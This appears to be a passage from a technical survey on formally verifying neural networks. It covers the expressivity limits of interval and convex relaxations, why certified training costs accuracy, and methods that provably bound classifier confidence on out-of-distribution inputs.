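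This limit is consistent with the approximation theorem, because the limit concerns exact analysis while the theorem allows an error. Within distance ε of 0, the function 1 − |x| is at least 1 − ε, and within distance ε of −2 or 2 it is at most −(1 − ε). If a network approximates the function with an IBP error of δ, IBP therefore certifies it at every radius below 1 − δ. A network with a smaller δ can bring this bound closer to 1, but IBP can't certify any single network at every radius below 1.

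With one hidden layer, IBP fails even at smaller radii. Mirman and colleagues place points two units apart and require outputs that alternate between 1 and −1. For a radius α of at most 1, IBP cannot certify any one-layer network at every point if there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, which is nine for a radius of 0.5 and 25 for a radius of 0.1. As in the tent network, units that have switched on stay on, and IBP adds up their absolute slopes even where the slopes cancel. One layer is enough for ordinary universal approximation and for robust classification of any number of these points, but not for IBP to prove that robustness. Mirman and colleagues say that two hidden layers are enough for the approximation theorem, and credit this to the 2020 paper on interval universal approximation.

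### Tighter relaxations and more inputs

Baader and colleagues (2023) study whether other relaxations can analyse networks exactly. The table shows whether every function in a class can be represented by a network that a given relaxation analyses exactly.

| Inputs | Relaxation | Monotone CPWL | Convex CPWL | All CPWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | IBP | Yes | No | No |
| One | DeepPoly | Yes | Yes | Open |
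| One | Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
| One | Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several | Triangle | No | No | No |

IBP can handle monotone functions of one input because they are sums of steps of the form

β − ReLU(β − s·ReLU(x − x₀)).

Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds each step exactly because the input appears only once in the step and every operation is monotone. If all the steps rise, each is smallest at the left end of an interval and largest at the right end, so adding their bounds gives exact bounds on their sum.

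IBP is imprecise even for the convex function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), giving it an upper bound of 2 between −1 and 1. The triangle relaxation bounds the two ReLUs by (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to the correct maximum of 1. A convex function with ten bends can be represented by 2¹⁰ one-layer networks, since the ReLU at each bend can open to the left or the right. The triangle relaxation analyses all of them precisely, whereas a version of DeepPoly that always uses the lower edge h ≥ 0 is precise only if every ReLU opens away from the function's minimum.

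With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation can't give exact bounds for max(x, y), which is both convex and monotone, whichever ReLU network computes it. Any such network has finitely many linear regions, so there is a point on the line x = y near which every unit either doesn't switch or switches exactly on that line. Baader and colleagues prove that near this point, y + ReLU(x − y) can replace the whole network without loosening the triangle's bounds. On the unit square, the triangle relaxation gives this formula an upper bound of 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. On a small square with side s, the error is s/2. This error vanishes as the square shrinks, so the result again doesn't rule out almost exact analysis.

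The failure is surprising because a monotone function is trivial to bound on a box. Its maximum is at the corner where all inputs are largest, and its minimum is at the opposite corner.

### The single-neuron barrier

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that a large family of verifiers, those that relax each ReLU separately, can't produce better bounds than the full triangle relaxation. The same limit applies to verifiers that solve the dual problem to search directly for the best provable bound.

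The fast methods in this family don't solve the linear program exactly, so better solvers might have closed the gap. Salman and colleagues tested this by computing the optimal bounds for every unit, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. Robust error is the share of test images that are misclassified or have an adversarial example. The exact solver had an hour per image and sometimes ran out of time, so its robust error is given as a range.

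| Training | Largest change per pixel | Robust error, exact solver | Upper bound, optimal triangle | Upper bound, fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With a convex relaxation | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the first two networks, solving the relaxation optimally lowers the bound by about ten points but leaves it at least 17 and 27 points too high, respectively, so most of the looseness comes from the relaxation, not the solver. The barrier hardly matters for the third network, whose training made its bounds tight. Salman and colleagues point out that a method limited by the barrier can still be good enough to train networks that it can certify.

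### Relaxing whole layers at once

Multi-neuron relaxations get past the single-neuron barrier, but Mao and colleagues prove that they have a barrier of their own. A network from their proof, without its scaling factor, has one input x between −1 and 1. Its first hidden layer computes u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x), and the rest of the network computes

|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − ½|,

with two ReLUs for each absolute value. As x increases, the point (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The output is never below ½ on this bent path. But the convex hull of the path contains (1, ½), the midpoint of its two ends, where the output would be 0. Even a relaxation that takes the exact convex hull of each layer must allow this point, so its lower bound is at most 0. Multiplying the output weights by a large number makes the error as large as we like.

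The fault lies in this particular network. For the same inputs, the function also equals

½ + ReLU(−x) + 2·ReLU(x − ½),

and since this is a sum of convex functions of one input, the ordinary triangle relaxation bounds it exactly. A better choice of network can thus achieve more than a much more expensive relaxation.

Treating several consecutive layers together doesn't remove the barrier. If a relaxation treats a fixed fraction of the layers together, short of all of them, Mao and colleagues insert layers that copy their input between the two halves of the network until no group of layers treated together includes both halves. The same convex hull then appears in the middle. Only a relaxation of all layers at once is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original problem. The incompleteness result also covers sigmoid and tanh networks.

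One of two ways to restore exact bounds is to add neurons that clip the output to its true range over the chosen input region. These neurons leave the function unchanged on that region and remove values that the relaxation allows but the function never takes there. This shows that a suitable network exists, but it isn't a usable method because we need to know the exact bounds to build the neurons.

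Mao and colleagues present this as something single-neuron relaxations can't do, but the results they compare use different standards. Their theorem covers one fixed input region, whereas the impossibility result for max(x, y) concerns exact bounds on every box. For one fixed region, even IBP is exact after suitable clipping. For example, f = y + ReLU(x − y) equals max(x, y), and so does the network 1 − ReLU(1 − f) on the unit square, where IBP gives it the exact bounds 0 and 1. On the square [0, ½]², IBP still gives this network an upper bound of 1 instead of ½. Joint relaxations do have an advantage under the stricter standard, because the convex hull of x, y and the ReLU's output gives exact bounds on max(x, y) for every box.

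The other way is to split the input region into polytopes that each stay convex through the layers. In the example with the bent path, one cut at x = 0 is enough, since each half of the path is straight. Branch and bound with a single-neuron relaxation would also have to split at x = ½ if it continued until every unit was stable. Mao and colleagues prove that the joint relaxation never needs more pieces under these rules and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. However, each piece takes far more computation to bound, and practical verifiers stop as soon as they have proved the property, often long before every unit is stable.

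### Why certified training costs accuracy

Certified training is meant to produce networks whose robustness a relaxation can prove. It computes the worst logit gaps that the relaxation allows around each training image and minimises the cross-entropy loss for those gaps. This greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. In 2019, Baader and colleagues reported that the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 was 32.04%. The network that achieved it had an ordinary accuracy of 49.49%, while uncertified networks exceeded 95%. In the 2026 verification tests described in the previous section, a network trained for changes of up to 8/255 still had an ordinary accuracy of only 57.7%.

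Mirman and colleagues attribute this gap to their impossibility theorem, but that seems doubtful. The theorem only shows that certificates can't cover every radius up to the point where the neighbourhoods of two classes touch. Images of different classes usually differ by far more than 16/255 in some pixel, so the neighbourhoods in the benchmarks don't come close to touching. At the benchmark radii, the approximation theorem guarantees that a network with IBP certificates exists whenever a robust classifier does. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training doesn't find one, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed.

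There is good evidence that the optimiser is part of the problem. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that tighter relaxations gave worse results in training, when they should give better ones. They trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations. IBP, the loosest, gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%, and DeepPoly, the tightest, gave 70.2%. A hybrid that relaxes unstable units as IBP does but treats everything else exactly reached 83.7%.

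The hybrid's result can't be due to limited expressivity, because better weights existed and training with the hybrid didn't reach them. For the same weights, the hybrid's bounds are always at least as tight as IBP's, so with the weights from IBP training it would certify at least the 86.8% of images that IBP certifies.

Jovanović and colleagues trace this to the shape of the training loss. Under some tight relaxations, the loss jumps when a weight changes slightly, or depends on the weights in a complicated way. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, by Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), gives the example of a small network, ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1. For w between 0 and 1, the network's true minimum is 1, but DeepPoly's lower bound is w. At w = 0, DeepPoly switches to its other lower edge and the bound jumps to 1. If w is 0.1,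 a gradient step to improve the bound would raise w, although lowering w to 0 would make the bound exact. IBP's lower bound is exact here and has no jump.

Balauca and colleagues (2025) smooth out such jumps by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. They minimised the smoothed loss either with PGPE, which uses no gradients, or with RGS, a gradient-based method that is up to 40 times faster. The table shows the certified accuracy in one of their comparisons.

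| Relaxation used in training | Ordinary gradients | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP (in between) | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

IBP performs best with ordinary gradients, but the tightest relaxation performs best with either kind of smoothing, so optimisation explains why looser relaxations often train better. However, the best result with smoothing is only 0.65 percentage points above IBP with ordinary gradients, so optimising tight relaxations better gains little in this comparison. The amount of smoothing also needs careful tuning. In one test, noise with a standard deviation of 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed a poor local minimum, but ten times as much flattened the loss almost completely.

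For a network of fixed size, expressivity may still account for part of the lost accuracy. According to earlier work that Mao and colleagues cite, IBP gives good bounds only if the weights have suitable signs, which leaves less freedom to fit the data. The leading training methods therefore combine adversarial examples with bounds that are deliberately too narrow to be valid, then certify the finished network with a valid method. None of these theorems gives a useful estimate of how large an accurate image classifier must be for IBP or the triangle relaxation to certify it, so we can't use them to work out how much of the accuracy gap better optimisation could close. Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations, which certifiers already use on finished networks but which, by their account, nobody has yet used in training.

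## Proving that confidence is low away from the data

Far from its training data, a classifier can have a large robustness certificate and be almost certain of a class, although no class is correct there. For such inputs we need a proof of a different property, that confidence stays below a threshold τ:

pₖ(x) ≤ τ for every input x in a set X and every class k.

To prove robustness, we only need to show that the logit of the predicted class stays above the K − 1 others. A bound on confidence must hold for all classes at once, so it depends on all K(K − 1) differences between pairs of logits, which for ten classes means 90 instead of 9. The predicted class may change within X as long as no class gets a high probability, and the proof doesn't require a correct label.

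With two classes, confidence is at most τ exactly when the logit gap is at most ln(τ/(1 − τ)), so an ordinary verifier can check this condition. With K > 2 classes, if no logit exceeds another by more than D anywhere in X, then confidence on X is at most 1/(1 + (K − 1)e⁻ᴰ). For ten classes and D = 1, this bound is 0.232.

The set X can be unbounded. In the tent network with two hidden layers, the last unit is off for every x ≥ 1, so interval bounds prove that the confidence is exactly 0.5 throughout that region. But if Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to a network, its confidence has no upper bound below 1 on any set that contains everything beyond some point on a typical ray. Guaranteeing low confidence everywhere far from the data therefore usually requires a different model.

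### Mixing in the density of the data

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combine a classifier with two density estimates. Let i(x) be the estimated density of familiar inputs, o(x) that of unfamiliar ones, and qₖ(x) the network's softmax probability for class k. Their model, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), returns

pₖ(x) = (qₖ(x)·i(x) + λ·o(x)/K) / (i(x) + λ·o(x)),

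where λ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs. The second term in the numerator is the same for every class, so the predicted class doesn't change.

Let r = i(x)/(λ·o(x)). Dividing the top and bottom by λ·o(x) and using only qₖ ≤ 1 gives

pₖ(x) ≤ (1/K + r)/(1 + r) ≤ (1 + (K − 1)r)/K.

This holds for any network, however overconfident, so we only have to show that r is small. Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians, and every Gaussian in o is wider than every Gaussian in i. Far from the data, i therefore falls faster than o, and r tends to zero.

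The simplest case has one Gaussian in each mixture, with the same centre and with widths σ and θ. At distance d from the centre,

r = (A/λ)·exp(−(d²/2)(1/σ² − 1/θ²)),

where A is the ratio of the two peak heights. No class has a probability above (1 + ε)/K if

d² ≥ 2·ln((K − 1)A/(ελ)) / (1/σ² − 1/θ²).

Meinke and Hein's theorem has the same structure, with extra terms for the distances between the centres and the distance to the nearest training point. It gives an explicit distance in every direction beyond which confidence is provably low, a guarantee that is impossible for an ordinary ReLU classifier.

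That distance depends on the number of inputs, because A = (θ/σ)ᵐ in m dimensions. With θ = 2σ, λ = 1, ten classes and ε = 0.1, it is 4.0σ for two inputs and 38.2σ for 784 pixels. A typical sample from the narrower Gaussian is 28σ from the centre in 784 dimensions. The change there is also abrupt. At 37.9σ, the familiar density is still more than 100 times the other density, so the network's own confidence is almost unchanged.

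The same formula works for a whole ball of radius R around x₀. If a Gaussian's centre is at distance d from x₀, its distance from any point in the ball lies between d − R and d + R. We can therefore compute i with the smallest distances and o with the largest, and their ratio bounds r throughout the ball. The proof doesn't require examining the network's linear regions.

Meinke and Hein tested this on five image data sets, using 200 images of uniform noise for each. Around each noise image, they found the largest ball in which CCU's confidence was provably at most 1.1/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes, this limit is 11%. They also attacked other classifiers by searching the same balls for images that produced high confidence. With ordinary training or Outlier Exposure, the attack always found an image with confidence above the median for real test images. With ACET, it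 succeeded in at most 3.5% of the balls.

Papers in this area measure detection by the AUC, the share of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image in which the familiar image has the higher confidence. A guaranteed AUC uses the certified upper bound over the ball in place of the unfamiliar image's confidence. CCU's guaranteed AUC for noise was 99.9% on SVHN, 98.7% on CIFAR-100 and 94.7% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, 5.3% of the real test images had a confidence below 11%.

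Compared with ordinary training, CCU raised the test error from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100. Meinke and Hein's claim that CCU loses no accuracy is therefore nearly true on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

### Interval bounds around unfamiliar photographs

Uniform noise looks nothing like a photograph, so it is the easiest case. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, bound the confidence around images from other classification tasks. Their method, guaranteed out-of-distribution detection (GOOD), uses IBP to find an upper bound Dₖₗ on fₖ − fₗ for every pair of classes. With Dₖₖ = 0, confidence in the box is at most the largest value, over all classes k, of

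1 / (exp(−Dₖ₁) + … + exp(−Dₖ_K)).

GOOD subtracts the output weights of the two classes before it applies the interval bounds. For example, if two logits are h and h + 0.1, with h between 0 and 5, bounding them separately allows a difference of up to 5.1, while subtracting first gives exactly 0.1.

Training minimises a simplified version of this bound on a large collection of unrelated photographs, along with the usual loss on the images the classifier is meant to recognise. For CIFAR-10, the collection still contained some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, and forcing low confidence around those pictures also lowered confidence on CIFAR-10 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore also trained GOOD₈₀, which applies the worst-case bound only to the easiest 80% of the unrelated images in each batch. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, GOOD₈₀ guarantees that confidence stays below 22.7% if each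 pixel value changes by at most 0.01.

On SVHN, with changes of up to 0.03, applying the bound to all unrelated images gave an accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for ordinary training, and a guaranteed AUC of 98.1% against CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.7%. The network's average confidence on letters, which it had never seen in training, was 27.1%, compared with 91.5% for the ordinary network. For changes of up to 0.3, however, the guaranteed AUC for letters was only 3.3%. An attack lowered the AUC to 53.8%, so the true worst-case AUC is between 3.3% and 53.8%.

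### Adding a certified detector to an ordinary classifier

GOOD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 90%, the same as for ordinary training of the same network. A standard ResNet-18 reaches 95%, but interval bounds are too loose for such deep networks. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, therefore certify only a small separate network. This detector estimates the probability s(x) that an input is familiar, and the combined model, ProoD, returns

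pₖ(x) = s(x)·qₖ(x) + (1 − s(x))/K.

This is CCU's formula with a neural network in place of the densities. Since qₖ ≤ 1, confidence is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K)s(x), so an upper bound on s limits the confidence in every class. For ten classes, s ≤ 0.14 guarantees that confidence is at most 22.6%. The classifier that computes qₖ can have any architecture.

The detector computes s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) with

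g(x) = b − c₁h₁(x) − c₂h₂(x) − …,

where the hⱼ are the outputs of its last hidden layer and every cⱼ is positive. Far along a ray, h(αx) = αu + v for fixed vectors u and v. ReLU outputs are never negative, so u has no negative entries. If at least one entry is positive, g tends to minus infinity, s tends to 0 and every class probability tends to 1/K. The detector is a ReLU network, so like any other it becomes certain far from the data. The signs of its output weights ensure that it becomes certain the input is unfamiliar.

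The exception is u = 0, when s stays constant. If all the hⱼ are zero, g equals b, its highest possible value. Units that stay off keep confidence low in the two-layer tent network, but in this detector they allow the classifier's overconfidence to persist, up to a limit slightly below 1. Meinke and colleagues used gradient ascent to look for directions in which s stays high, but s fell to zero along all 100 directions they found. Unlike CCU's theorem, ProoD's doesn't specify how far away the input must be.

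The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value. All of them except ordinary training used the same collection of unrelated photographs.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC, CIFAR-100 | Guaranteed AUC, CIFAR-100 | AUC, SVHN | Guaranteed AUC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 90.0% | 0% | 93.8% | 0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 95.5% | 96.1% | 0% | 99.2% | 0% |
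| GOOD₈₀ | 90.1% | 87.2% | 42.5% | 94.2% | 37.5% |
| GOOD, all images | 90.1% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 74.9% | 56.3% |
| ProoD | 95.5% | 96.0% | 41.9% | 99.5% | 48.8% |

ProoD keeps the accuracy of Outlier Exposure and most of GOOD's guarantee. It also works on tasks where GOOD fails. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed below 25%, whereas ProoD reached 77.2%, compared with 77.4% for ordinary training. But ProoD's guaranteed AUCs on CIFAR-100 were only 9% to 23%. On nine groups of animals from ImageNet, its guaranteed AUCs were 53% to 67% and its accuracy was 97.3%.

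In the main experiments, attacks lowered ProoD's AUC to within 1.4 percentage points of the guaranteed value, so the bounds are nearly exact. A better verifier would hardly raise the guaranteed values, because the trained network limits them.

The guarantees also do little to help decide which inputs to reject. If a threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, ProoD's certificates can't rule out that 99.9% to 100% of unfamiliar images also pass after a change of 0.01 per pixel value. In the attacks, at least 98.7% passed. The guaranteed AUC is still well above zero because it also counts the most confident familiar images, whose confidence exceeds the certified bounds.

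Part of the reason is a deliberate trade-off. The detector's training treats familiar and unfamiliar images as equally common, which makes s low even for many familiar images. Meinke and colleagues therefore added 3 to b for CIFAR-10, which multiplies the odds that an input is familiar by about 20. This improves ordinary detection but weakens the guarantee.

### Networks with random weights or noisy inputs

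For a network that averages over random weights, a bound for the worst possible weights is too pessimistic. If dropout makes a two-class network's logit gap 6 or −6 with equal probability, the average probability of each class is 0.5, but the worst-case confidence over the random choices is 0.998.

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) verify such averages directly in *Make Sure You're Unsure*. They define a probabilistic specification as a condition on the distribution of the network's outputs that must hold for every input distribution in a given set. For example, the average softmax probability of each class must be at most τ for every noise distribution of a certain kind around an image.

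Let y₁, …, y_n be the random outputs of successive layers and c(y_n) the softmax probability of one class. For any functions λ₁, …, λ_n, the average of c(y_n) equals the average of

[c(y_n) − λ_n(y_n)] + [λ_n(y_n) − λ_{n−1}(y_{n−1})] + … + [λ₂(y₂) − λ₁(y₁)] + λ₁(y₁),

because all the added terms cancel. We can bound each bracket separately, using the average of λₖ₊₁ over one layer's randomness for each possible input to that layer. The sum of these bounds is valid for any choice of functions, and the best choice makes it exact. In the dropout example, if we know only that the gap lies between −6 and 6 and averages 0, a linear function gives a bound of 0.66. This is above the true 0.5 but far below 0.998.

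Berrada and colleagues applied linear functions to networks that had not been trained to be verifiable. For a Bayesian network trained on MNIST, the guaranteed AUC for distinguishing digits from letters was 65.0% for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, compared with 55.4% for ordinary bound propagation. For three dropout networks trained on CIFAR-10, the guaranteed AUC rose from 0% to between 25.6% and 29.5%, but only for changes of up to 0.001 per pixel. That is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so the guarantee around one such image covers no other 8-bit image.

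The method also works only with bounded random weights, so Berrada and colleagues cut off the Gaussian weights at three standard deviations. Its softmax step takes time of order 3ᴷ for K classes, which is about 59,000 for ten classes and 5 × 10⁴⁷ for a hundred.

Randomised smoothing can also bound confidence, and *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses it to certify confidence and calibration. If a class has average probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, its average probability at any point within Euclidean distance R is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ). For p = 0.12, σ = 0.5 and R = 0.25, the bound is 0.25.

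"Certified" can also refer to error rates. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) sets a rejection threshold using recent unlabelled inputs, some of them unfamiliar. If at most 20% of the inputs are unfamiliar, a threshold that rejects at most 4% of all inputs rejects at most 4/80 = 5% of the familiar ones. The full theorem also allows for sampling error, and it assumes independent inputs from an unchanging distribution. It limits how often familiar inputs are rejected, but it doesn't bound the classifier's confidence on any set of inputs.

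### What counts as away from the data

GOOD and ProoD certify low confidence in small boxes around selected images. A box of radius 0.01 around a CIFAR-10 image fills at most 10⁻⁵²¹⁹ of the space of possible images, so no realistic number of boxes could cover that space. The guarantees extend to image collections the networks didn't see in training, but each new image needs its own proof. Results also depend on the unrelated photographs used in training. When Meinke and colleagues switched to a different collection of these photographs, ProoD's ordinary AUC for CIFAR-100 images fell from 96.0% to 89.8%.

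CCU's guarantee covers everything beyond a certain distance from the training data, so it depends on how distance is measured. Euclidean distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how different two pictures are, since moving an object slightly to one side can change many pixels. Meinke and Hein therefore rescale the pixel space so that a change counts for more in directions where the training images vary less. A change in one direction can count up to 1,000 times as much as a change of the same size in another. A stray bright pixel in the normally black corner of a digit image can therefore put the image far from the data, even though the digit is still easy to read.

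A guarantee under one distance measure may be worthless under another. Bitterwolf and colleagues converted CCU's certificates to the maximum norm by finding a ball large enough to contain the whole box. With 3,072 pixel values, the corners of a box of radius 0.01 are a Euclidean distance of about 0.55 from its centre, and rescaling can make this distance much larger. The resulting bounds were useless because, even for uniform noise, they were higher than the classifier's highest confidence on real test images.

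Meinke and Hein trained a version of ACET on uniform noise with each pixel value changed by up to 0.3, then attacked it inside CCU's balls. The attack succeeded in 64.5% of the balls for CIFAR-10 and in more than 95% for SVHN and CIFAR-100.

The choice is easier when the inputs have units. In the earlier creatinine example, a hospital could require confidence below 60% whenever creatinine is between 20 and 100 milligrams per decilitre and all other inputs are within their usual ranges. These inputs form a box whose limits have a clear medical meaning. If the classifier has few inputs, as the aircraft networks do, a complete verifier might be able to prove this property or find inputs on which the classifier is too confident.
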